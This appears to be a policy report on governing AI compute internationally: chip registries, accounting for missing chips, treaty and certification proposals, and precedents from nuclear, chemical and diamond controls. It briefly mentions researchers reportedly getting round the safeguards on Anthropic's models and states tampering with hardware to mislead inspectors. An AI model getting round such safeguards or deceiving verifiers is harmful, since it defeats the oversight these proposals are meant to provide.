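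When a chip changes hands, the buyer and seller should both confirm it. The buyer's confirmation matters more, because a seller could otherwise escape responsibility for a chip by naming a buyer who never received it. The OHGOOD proposal suggests giving them seven days to report the transfer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would instead require governments to give at least 14 days' notice before any transfer, even within one country. Advance notice lets inspectors watch a shipment, but it would slow down every small resale.

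Owners also have to report chips that break. A dishonest owner could report 500 working chips as broken and sell them, so the registrar should ask for proof, for example by having owners return broken chips to the manufacturer. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate found at an American supercomputing centre, an owner of 10,000 chips would report about 45 failures a year, so a report of 500 would need an explanation.

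The register contains only companies' claims until somebody checks it against the chips themselves, through inspections, random return requests or location checks. The OHGOOD proposal adds a financial incentive. The chip's maker would pay a deposit of perhaps 5% of the price, and whoever owned the chip would get it back in five yearly instalments. On a $35,000 chip that is $350 a year, enough to persuade an honest company to keep its records current. A smuggler who can get $62,500 for the chip in China would willingly give up the deposit, but leaving it unclaimed would show the registrar which owner to ask about the chip.

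### Two plans for a registry

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building the system in phases. The United States and its allies would first give each of the most advanced chips a unique identity and log its transfers from factory to destruction. They would also share limited, aggregated data about large data centres and cloud computing jobs. The next phase would establish a chain of custody, making the last recorded holder of a diverted chip responsible for it, and auditors would make random visits to factories, sellers and data centres. Later phases would add security features to the chips and eventually withhold chips from countries outside the agreement.

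Belfield thinks a basic registry could need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That would cover a large part of the supply cheaply, but it would miss the companies through which chips have allegedly been diverted. In the Super Micro case, the registry might show Nvidia's sale to the server builder but not the builder's sale to the company in Southeast Asia. A useful registry would also need reports from server builders, distributors, resellers and smaller cloud companies.

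The plan to share data on data centres also has a weaker basis than it did in 2024. It built on reports that President Biden's AI order required from American companies, and President Trump has since revoked that order. Governments would need new reporting laws before they had much to share.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose separate records of chip production and ownership. Under their "global compute supply registry", every factory making covered chips would report its volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international body. A chain-of-custody system would track individual chips, and inspectors would carry out scheduled and surprise audits. A government could use the registry to investigate a customer or refuse a licence to an exporter whose reports looked odd, but the registry itself could not block a sale.

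One proposal is to record chips' serial numbers on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter afterwards. This would stop an official from quietly changing an old entry, but it would preserve false reports as well as true ones. Audits would probably be a better use of the money.

### Why count chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that tracking chips is more reliable than looking for data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide, but developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so someone breaking an agreement could use 20 sites of 5,000 chips instead of one with 100,000. Each site would need about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a government could probably conceal that.

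Inspectors who started with data centres would also waste much of their time, because most data centre capacity has nothing to do with AI. Some of it runs secret government networks that no foreign inspector will be allowed to see. The most advanced AI chips, however, come from fewer than 20 factories. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a registry of chip owners and locations would take less than a year to develop, assuming governments strongly want one.

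Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 of the chips fit in a 12-metre container.

Splitting a training run between sites also makes it less efficient. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that the developer then needs more chips in total, which makes it harder to avoid a register that covers most of the supply.

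A register cannot help find chips that were never recorded in it, so Scher and Thiergart would still watch for undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to matter mainly when the register starts. If the registrar then recorded every new chip, undeclared data centres would get no new chips.

### A balance for 100,000 chips

Suppose a factory has produced 100,000 H100s. Owners have retired 500, and inspectors and location checks have accounted for 97,000:

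100,000 − 500 − 97,000 = 2,500 unaccounted for

2,500 × 15,832 = 39,580,000 TPP

39,580,000 ÷ 12,000,000 ≈ 3.3

The missing chips have about 3.3 times the computing power that triggers the remote access rule. Running at 40% of their peak rate, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in under four months, enough to train a model that EU law would presume to pose systemic risk. If they were all in one place, they would draw about 2.5 megawatts, so satellites probably wouldn't detect them.

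Chips can be missing from the count without having been stolen. Suppose the factory sold the 100,000 chips evenly over a year, and each buyer had a week to report its purchase. About 1,900 chips could be awaiting a report on the day of the count. If all of those were reported the following week, about 600 would still be missing, and their combined computing power would be below the rule's limit. Mistyped serial numbers, unreported repairs or servers moved to another building might explain many of those.

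Nuclear inspectors have a name for such a gap, "material unaccounted for". A nuclear plant records what enters and leaves each part of the site, and periodically measures what is there:

Unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments and known losses − measured closing stock

The IAEA compares the result with the error it would expect from the plant's measurements, and investigates if the gap is too large for that error to explain. It also tracks the gap over time, because repeated thefts add up. Honest errors partly cancel out, since some make the stock look too large and others too small.

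Even an innocent gap in the accounts can be alarming. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the plutonium measured at its Tokai reprocessing plant over 25 years was 206 kilograms less than expected. That was only about 3% of the total, but the IAEA assumes that eight kilograms could be enough for a bomb. Officials later reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kilograms, after attributing much of the shortfall to waste and radioactive decay. A small percentage gap would not be reassuring for chips either. If the world's stock is about 20 million, a 2.5% gap would be 500,000 chips.

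Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them one by one. In principle, the number found should match the number recorded exactly, as it should for sealed nuclear fuel rods. If 2,500 chips are missing, the registrar can list their serial numbers and ask each chip's last recorded holder what happened. If 500 owners are missing five chips each, the most likely explanation is poor record-keeping. If one reseller bought all 2,500 and cannot produce any, the registrar should suspect diversion.

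### Who would keep the register

| Registrar | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One government, probably the United States | It has licence and export records, and can punish false reports | Foreign buyers may regard the register as surveillance |
| A group of allies | It could include chip designers, memory makers and trading centres | Each member needs its own reporting law, and China would be outside |
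| Manufacturers | They know the serial numbers and repair histories | They can lose track after a resale and profit from the sales they report |
| A neutral office | Rival governments could all contribute | It depends on governments to obtain the records |

The United States could start soonest, since sellers already send BIS monthly reports on some shipments. A version of the Chip Security Act summarised by PolicyRisk would let the Commerce Department keep a record of every covered chip that companies export, including its current location and end user, and require licence holders to supply the information. But the record would omit chips that had never left the United States, and Commerce would need another way to get reports from buyers that can import chips without a licence, such as a German university.

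The industry group ITI warns in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a government tracking mandate would push foreign customers towards other suppliers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* suggests that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could gain if buyers saw their products as less political. ITI has an interest in raising this concern because its members sell the American products in question, but the concern is reasonable. It would be stronger if those other countries made comparable chips in large numbers.

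An allied register would make more sense to buyers in the countries that helped run it. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration have said they will work together against the smuggling of AI technologies, so they could start one. Their register would cover several important points in the trade, but it would still need Taiwan and Malaysia.

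Manufacturers have some of the best data, from Nvidia's location software and warranty records like those Bloomberg used to trace the rack in Shanghai. But AMD would not want to send its customer list to Nvidia, and neither company should decide whether its own missing chips deserve an investigation.

The OHGOOD proposal would give the whole register to an international non-profit body. In the nuclear system, governments keep the detailed accounts and the IAEA checks them. The nuclear model is probably better for chips, because governments can compel companies to report and a small international office cannot. The office could compare the national accounts. If Taiwan reported shipping 1,000 servers to Malaysia and Malaysia recorded 940 arriving, the office would ask both governments about the other 60, which would not require the right to enter a building.

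Many governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, which would complicate this. The IAEA faces the same problem but still inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites, even though Taiwan is not a member.

### Protecting commercial secrets

The OHGOOD proposal considers letting each government see only the register's entries for chips in its own country, letting all member governments see the whole register, or giving approved researchers access as well. It favors making the whole register public, noting that the IAEA publishes the locations of nuclear reactors and that outsiders could help find dangerous uses of chips.

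The office could publish each country's total computing power but keep serial numbers, owners and addresses confidential. If it published every owner and location, a company's rivals could see it preparing to train a large model, and an enemy could use the register as a list of targets. Strikes on Amazon's sites in the UAE show that this risk is real. For most comparisons between national accounts, the office would need only the serial numbers and the countries involved, not customers' names or prices.

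### Chips sold before the register began

Millions of AI chips are already in use, and nobody has a complete list of them. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which estimated the worldwide total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million, about 78%, to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. The data centres it had identified held about 15% of the total, though it had looked only for large ones.

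Many of the chips without a named owner belong to ordinary businesses that researchers could probably identify with more work. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for. Even if everyone followed the new register's rules, this gap would be 400 times the one in the example.

When South Africa joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after years of producing bomb-grade uranium, the IAEA had to judge whether the country's first declaration was complete. Inspectors did this by going through the plants' old operating records. In 1992, they tested North Korea's declaration and found signs that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. For chips, the equivalent would be to reconstruct past production from the records of TSMC, Nvidia and the packaging companies, then ask each buyer what it still had and to whom it had sold the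 rest.

Registration could also be required for repairs and software updates. Most legitimate owners would then have a reason to come forward, especially if governments promised not to punish late registration.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, recommends looking for existing chip stockpiles now, because chips become harder to trace as they spread among small owners. It also recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from large data centres instead. This would simplify the register, but a small company would then depend on a cloud provider that might also be its competitor.

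Older chips will matter less as better ones appear. Belfield argues that companies cannot stockpile advanced chips for long, because new generations make them uncompetitive within a few years. The argument is more convincing for training the best models than for running existing ones, which old H100s can still do well.

### Weaker chips and Chinese chips

A register that covered only the most powerful chips would encourage buyers to use more of the weaker ones. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just below the cutoff for the US control list, but 107 of them have about the same combined TPP as 16 H100s. The draft treaty sets its threshold for declaring a cluster at 16 H100s because individuals rarely own that many. A registrar could likewise require a report whenever a buyer's combined TPP passed a certain level, whichever chips it had bought. The registrar would then not need to track every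 sale of a single weaker chip.

Huawei already makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of its Ascend 910C "super-nodes", groups of closely linked chips, are in use. If each is the standard version with 384 chips, they contain more than 384,000 chips in total.

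For 2026 Huawei was aiming to produce about 750,000 of its newer Ascend 950PR chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei rates the chip at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 8,000, around half that of an H100:

750,000 × 8,000 = 6,000,000,000 TPP

6,000,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 379,000 H100s

This is a production target, and actual output may be lower because SMIC, which makes the chips, gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. But even half the planned output would add up to many times the 2,500 missing H100s. A register without China could account for every chip from TSMC and still leave out this much computing power.

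The United States could not obtain these figures by threatening to cut off supplies, because a Chinese company designs the chips and a Chinese factory makes them. Checking memory shipments would also be less useful, since Huawei has developed its own high-bandwidth memory. Outsiders would have to estimate production from factory equipment, company accounts and intelligence. China might agree to exchange annual totals with the United States, but it has little reason to give an American registrar its chips' serial numbers.

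For now, most of these chips stay in China. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company had no plans for large-scale exports because demand at home exceeded supply, but that it might send limited quantities to some countries with urgent needs (Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*). Exports could increase as production grows, so governments in places such as Malaysia should ask data centres to report all their AI chips, including Chinese ones, instead of relying only on reports from American manufacturers.

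### Rented chips and hosted models

A register of owners would reveal little about who uses the chips. It might show that a Norwegian company had 5,000 H100s, but not that it had rented 500 of them to an Irish start-up controlled from Shenzhen. If the start-up rented another 500 in Sweden, both data centres' entries would still be correct, but neither would show that it was renting 1,000 in total.

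The OHGOOD proposal would have cloud companies report rentals within seven days, with simpler records for low-risk customers. If the reports included each customer's real owners, the registrar could add up the Norwegian and Swedish rentals. Belfield would have governments start by sharing aggregated figures, which might show a rise in large cloud jobs but would not necessarily identify the start-up. Reporting every hourly rental would create a huge number of entries, so a practical system would probably cover only customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing power.

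The register would contain even less information about access to models. If a company in Shenzhen sends a million questions to a model in Virginia, the chips that process them still belong to an American cloud company, and their entries do not change. The register also would not reveal a stolen copy of a model's weights, because the thief can run a model with a trillion weights on two eight-chip servers bought and registered in the ordinary way.

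## Proposals for international inspectors and treaty bodies

A register can show who owns a chip, but someone still has to decide what the owner may do with it and enforce those rules. Researchers have proposed several international bodies to do this. Some would send inspectors into data centres. Others would assess each country's own regulator, and members would stop selling chips to countries that failed the assessment.

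Governments are discussing AI institutions in more general terms. *Look to the Skies*, an essay that recommends civil aviation as a model for AI, lists what they proposed at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Türkiye wanted a UN convention, Singapore wanted a framework convention, and Germany wanted mandatory testing and incident reports. Finland and Norway led a declaration, backed by more than 30 countries, urging governments to explore whether AI needs a new institution. None of the proposals the essay lists would involve checking chip sales or inspecting data centres.

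### A ban on large training runs

The most demanding proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They fear that AI much smarter than people at every mental task could cause human extinction, and they want to stop companies from building it until someone knows how to make it safe.

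The United States and China would lead the proposed agreement and be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. The drafters hope nearly every country would join, some under pressure.

Training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low by today's standards. By the drafters' figures, DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and anyone can already download both. A data centre can rent 757 H100s to a Chinese company without a US licence. At 40% of their peak rate, those chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days.

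Any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform 10²² operations in about 18 days and 10²⁴, enough to break the ban, in about five years. Twenty such clusters linked together could in theory reach 10²⁴ in three months, though slow connections between the sites would make it take longer.

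Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. They would first check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. The drafters hope that tamper-resistant features in the chips could later replace many of the visits. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because a better method could make a small training run dangerous. Members would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this restriction.

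The United States and China would also collect their own evidence about each other. The Executive Council governs the agreement, so it would presumably decide whether a country had broken it, but a council with two members could hardly rule against either. Against other countries, the members could impose sanctions and visa bans and cut the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. If these measures failed, the two members could disrupt the offending project, even in a country that had never joined the agreement.

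*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would let large training runs continue under supervision. Auditors would examine the models, information security and management of any developer whose training run exceeded a certain amount of computing. An international network of government AI safety institutes could pause the work if it found the risk unacceptable. No institute has that much power today, and Britain's depends on the US government's goodwill to test American models before release.

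### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organisation should certify countries instead of companies. Each government would license and inspect its own civilian AI developers. The organisation would set minimum standards, assess how well each national regulator applied them, and withdraw its certificate from a country that fell short. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export AI chips to those countries.

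Civil aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but it cannot ground a plane. The United States does its own assessments against the same standards. When it downgraded Mexico's air safety rating in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States for more than two years. This gave Mexico's government a strong reason to fix the problem without a foreign inspector taking over its work.

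The import ban would be much harder to apply to AI than to airlines. A customs officer can see which airline owns a plane but cannot tell whether a car maker used an uncertified model to design a gearbox.

Belfield concentrates on chips, which makes his version easier to enforce. His proposed International AI Agency would help its members with research and access to AI, and check that their national rules worked. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. A country that lost its certificate would get no new chips, but its old ones would keep working.

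Developers in a certified country would have to tell their regulator about very large training runs in advance, and might eventually need its approval for them. They would also have to protect their model weights and submit to independent tests before release. The agency would begin with evaluations and common standards, and only later try out data centre inspections.

Belfield also describes a way for auditors to look for undeclared training without learning what anyone is computing. They would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response might mean that the chip was being used for a training run the developer had not declared, and the auditors could ask the operator to explain.

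He thinks governments have more leverage over chips than over nuclear technology. Each of the civilian goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has six to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. His argument is weaker now than when he made it in 2024. If Huawei begins to export in large quantities, an uncertified country could buy from a supplier outside the agreement.

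A proposal known as "Chips for Peace" relies on control of the chip supply as leverage. A participant in a Lawfare discussion of the idea pointed out that a handful of democracies in East Asia, Europe and North America dominate that supply and could set rules for how buyers use the computing power. Member countries would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI, and try to keep outsiders from undercutting them.

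Countries without chip factories could instead use access to their markets as leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, in which India, Japan, Brazil, EU members and others would admit only AI companies that accepted safety tests and independent audits. This could influence an American developer that wants foreign customers, but it would not affect chip smugglers or resellers.

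In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Trager sees very little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI. He now suggests starting with something more modest, an international body that would set standards for AI, modelled on the bodies that set them for global finance.

### What US and Chinese experts proposed

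The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports recommendations that an American and a Chinese scholar published shortly before the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The scholars, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, both belong to a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. The headline is a little misleading, because "safeguards" in the nuclear field means inspections, and the article mentions none.

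Sisson proposes that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants both governments to agree that AI will never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons and to adopt a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents.

Only the two governments would take part. They would report accidents to each other, but each would have to judge the other's explanation for itself, because nobody would inspect anything or rule on a breach. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that a hotline would help much, because Chinese officials refused American calls on an existing one during the 2023 dispute over a suspected spy balloon.

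*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that US–China talks be limited to a modest exchange of technical practices, leaving out export controls and access to US models. Leaving these out may help the talks survive, but it also means they cannot produce an agreement on who may buy or rent computing power.

| Proposal | Sales of chips | Use of computing power | Access to models |
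|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Tracks chips and controls exports | International monitoring at data centres | Leaves current models available |
| Conditional safety treaty | No | Oversight above a threshold | Audits of models, but no check on individual users |
| Trager and colleagues (2023) | Members can refuse exports to uncertified countries | National regulators | Members refuse AI products from uncertified countries |
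| Belfield | Only certified countries can import advanced chips | National regulators, with international inspections later | National regulators could approve releases |
| Sisson and Jiang | No | Limits on some military uses | No |

None of these would do what the US government did in June 2026, when it decided which foreigners could use a particular hosted model.

### A cluster rented to an outsider

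Suppose a cloud company in Norway rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days to a developer in Kazakhstan that wants to train a model. Norway has joined the agreement and Kazakhstan has not. At 40% of the chips' peak rate, the developer could perform:

5,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations

Kazakhstan is not under a US arms embargo, so the US remote access rule does not require a licence for this rental if the developer has no Chinese parent and is not training for a Chinese client.

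The draft superintelligence treaty would forbid the training run, which is about 15 times the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Kazakhstan's absence from the treaty would make no difference, because the chips are in Norway and the limit applies to anyone who uses them. With approval, the developer could train for just under six days before reaching the limit. It could spend the rest of the 90 days running existing models if inspectors could confirm that it was doing nothing else.

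Under Trager and colleagues' plan, the Norwegian regulator would rule on this rental. The international organisation would not, but its assessors might later ask how the regulator had handled it. Because no chips would leave Norway, a ban on exporting chips to uncertified countries would not apply unless members had extended it to rentals. If the developer then took the finished weights home and sold a service from Almaty, other members could refuse to import that service.

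Belfield's import rule would leave the same gap. Kazakhstan could not buy the 5,000 chips, but its developer could rent them, as Chinese companies did in Malaysia before November 2026. Norway would probably know about the training run, because its own rules would have to require advance notice. To keep computing power from uncertified countries, the Secure Chips Agreement would need to treat a large rental like an import. The Sisson and Jiang proposals would not cover the rental.

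The agreement would have far less effect if the chips were in Kazakhstan and the customer in Norway, because inspectors could question the customer but would have no right to visit the data centre. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compared nine areas of AI policy and found strong benefits in international rules for companies that provide computing power. Among other factors, it considered whether companies could move to the country with the weakest rules. A customer that Norway turned away could easily move this way if any country with enough chips stayed outside the agreement.

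### Nuclear, chemical and diamond controls

People who design AI agreements often borrow from older ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines nuclear, chemical, biological and export control agreements, including cases where countries broke the rules. Nuclear safeguards, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Kimberley Process for diamonds all combine reporting with limits on trade, but they differ in who checks compliance.

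| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Kimberley Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| What countries declare | Nuclear material and facilities | Weapons stocks, certain chemicals and the plants that handle them | Production and trade of rough diamonds |
| Who checks | IAEA inspectors | Inspectors from a permanent organisation in The Hague | Teams from other participants |
| Who judges a breach | A board of 35 states | A council of 41 states, and a conference of all members | All participants, by consensus |
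| Main limit on trade | Most countries can buy nuclear goods only under safeguards | No trade with non-members in the most dangerous chemicals | No trade in rough diamonds with non-participants |

The nuclear system separates inspection from punishment. IAEA inspectors report what they find, the agency's board decides whether a country has complied, and the board can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The process can be slow. The board found Iran in breach in September 2005, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions until 15 months later. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach again, and Israel attacked the country the next day. An AI inspectorate would similarly have little control over what governments did with its findings.

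Important countries can also get exceptions. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and keeps its military nuclear sites closed to inspectors, but in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers, at US urging, agreed to sell to it anyway. Members of a chip agreement might likewise find it much harder to refuse India or the United Arab Emirates than to refuse Kazakhstan.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that the year's conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed final document. This suggests that rivals would struggle to negotiate a new treaty on AI. It is weaker evidence about whether inspectors can do their job, since the IAEA works under separate agreements that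 did not expire.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the best model for trade. Since 2000 its members have been barred from trading certain chemicals with non-members, including some with ordinary uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. When one member sends another even a small amount of a nerve agent for research, both governments must notify the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 30 days beforehand. A chip agreement could copy both rules. But 193 countries belong to the convention, so its members give up almost no trade. The first ten members of a chip agreement would lose many more customers.

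Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever used this right. Governments may worry about being wrong, or about the other country demanding an inspection in return. The penalties for violations are also mild. Syria lost its vote in the organisation that oversees the convention in 2021, four years after its air force attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin.

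The Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, requires much less. A government seals each shipment of rough diamonds in a tamper-resistant container and certifies that the stones have not financed rebels. Participants accept shipments only from one another, publish their trade figures and visit each other to review controls. In 2004 they removed the Republic of Congo because it could not explain why it exported far more diamonds than it mined. A chip scheme could likewise catch a trading centre whose trade figures do not match.

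The Kimberley Process has no standing inspectorate, and any participant can block a decision. Its definition of a conflict diamond covers only those that finance rebels, which excluded abuses by Zimbabwe's security forces in the Marange diamond fields. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped to create the scheme, left in 2011. A similar scheme for chips would have a further problem because chips, unlike diamonds, can be rented out over the internet. A certificate could correctly show that 5,000 chips had gone to Norway without revealing that a developer in Kazakhstan was using them.

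Members of the World Trade Organization gave the diamond scheme a waiver from their trade rules so that its participants could refuse diamonds from non-participants. A club that certified countries for AI could use this precedent to ask for a similar waiver, instead of relying on the disputed security exception.

### Sovereignty and secrets

Many governments would object to foreign inspectors in their data centres, some of which run police, tax or military systems. Certification reduces the intrusion, since a country's own officials would visit the sites and the international assessors would mostly examine those officials' work. But a country that needs chips and can get them only with a certificate would still be under pressure to join.

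The objection that an international body would limit national freedom is more convincing from the United States or China than from a country that buys its chips abroad. Malaysia, for example, already depends on rules that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes, and it has no vote on them. An international body might take away some of Malaysia's freedom, but it could also give the country a say in the rules and a way to appeal decisions.

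*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* considers giving an international organisation a monopoly on the most advanced AI, a more drastic option that many scholars and officials favoured for nuclear technology in the 1940s. Monitoring could be less invasive because nobody else would be allowed to work on such AI, but countries might lose more sovereignty. The paper concludes that it is too early to tell whether a monopoly, a verification system or a non-proliferation system is the most feasible.

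Secrecy has blocked inspection agreements before. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* cites early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks.

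The article argues that AI makes this problem worse, because solving one difficulty can aggravate another. For example, inspectors who use better software to analyse a data centre's logs will detect more undeclared training, but they may also learn how the developer trains its models. If the developer then restricts the logs, the inspectors become less certain, and politicians at home can use that uncertainty to demand more access.

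Cryptography might let future chips prove how they were used without revealing the details of the training. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University, considers some approaches workable, particularly for data centres that can run privacy-preserving computations. It describes much poorer prospects for detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons, which governments would be very reluctant to let anyone examine.

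When inspectors visit a chemical plant, the host can cover equipment and papers unrelated to the inspection, but must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in some other way. A cloud company could hide customers' names and code on the same terms.

How much an inspection exposes depends on what the inspectors need to know. They can count 5,000 chips in Norway without learning anything about the models trained on them. To check that a developer has stayed below 10²⁴ operations, they need its usage records, and to judge whether a finished model is dangerous, they have to test it. An agreement limited to the trade in chips would therefore put far fewer secrets at risk than one that limited training.

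### Whether the checks are ready

Current verification methods are not ready for the most ambitious of these treaties. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an outline of ways to verify AI agreements, warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. A government that could tamper with the hardware could show inspectors a weaker model than the one it had trained. Even if inspectors were shown the right model, they might misjudge it, because AI systems are improving faster than people's ability to test them.

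An international inspectorate would need national offices that could answer its questions, and at present neither the United States nor China could answer many of them. Governments have spent little on the people who would do this work. The main US government office for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China has stronger powers over its companies but spreads them across several agencies, with no specialised central body for AI safety.

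A limit on training also weakens over time, because as developers find better methods, they can train a more capable model with the same number of operations. MIRI's draft agreement acknowledges this and would let the council change the limits, but every reduction would need the agreement of governments that had reasons to resist it.

One proposal is for governments to fund better verification methods before they need them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend faster work on verification technology, although they are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm. If a crisis persuaded the United States and China to negotiate, it would be too late to start designing secure chips.

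The MIRI drafters believe their agreement would work technically if countries adopted it today. They expect verification to become harder the longer countries wait, as chips spread, more companies learn to make them, and training methods improve.

These methods are immature, which is a good reason not to rely on a treaty that would fail if one country hid a single training run. Their immaturity matters less as an objection to an agreement on declaring chip sales, because customs officers and auditors already know how to compare two governments' trade figures.

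### Why a leader would join

A country that is ahead in AI has less reason to accept limits than one that is behind. *Proving the Negative* considers an agreement in which the United States and China would only have to declare their largest training runs to each other. If both expected to remain close rivals, each might value the warning it got from the other's declarations. But if the leader thought a large enough lead would give it a lasting advantage, it would see its own declarations as only helping its rival catch up.

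MIRI admits that its proposed treaty would give up America's lead. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If that is right, Washington would not give up very much. An official who thinks six months could decide the contest will disagree, and may also expect Beijing to sign the treaty and cheat.

China has its own reasons for doubt, since an agreement that froze the number and location of chips would preserve the American advantage in hardware. Offering China better chips might persuade it to accept inspections, but the US has spent years restricting its access to them. Fist and colleagues would rather the US first extend its lead over China, partly to gain leverage in later negotiations.

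Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may be politically possible only in a crisis. That seems plausible, since governments strengthened nuclear inspections only after discovering Iraq's secret programme. But a crisis also encourages governments to rush, as the Commerce Department did with its June order to Anthropic.

### Who would control the inspectors

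The strongest states could use an international body to serve themselves. The MIRI draft would let them do so openly, on the view that power over the agreement should reflect power in the world. A Malaysian data centre might get the same answer from a council led by Washington and Beijing as it now gets from BIS. A club of chip-making democracies would have a similar problem, because its members would write rules for their own companies' customers and competitors.

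Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, responds to the related complaint that companies or politicians would capture any US agency that reviewed AI models. He argues that such capture has already happened without an agency. Before the June order against Anthropic, Amazon researchers reportedly found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it. It is unclear whether anyone independent checked the finding before the government acted. Rasser proposes that an agency established by law review models, with protections against capture and a path towards recognising allies' reviews.

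He argues persuasively that a fixed procedure is needed, but foreign buyers would benefit less from his proposal because they would depend on an American agency until their own governments won recognition. An international body could go further by letting the accused country see the evidence and excluding that country and its main commercial rivals from the vote.

Others worry that the monitor might become too strong. An organisation that knew the location of every large cluster and could stop any training run would have enormous power over the economy, and so would any government that gained control of it. It could block competitors' projects while letting its favourites continue. Fist and colleagues want governments to avoid creating a regulator that is easy to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. The MIRI drafters acknowledge that their treaty would create some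 risk of authoritarian control, though they think the present race carries more.

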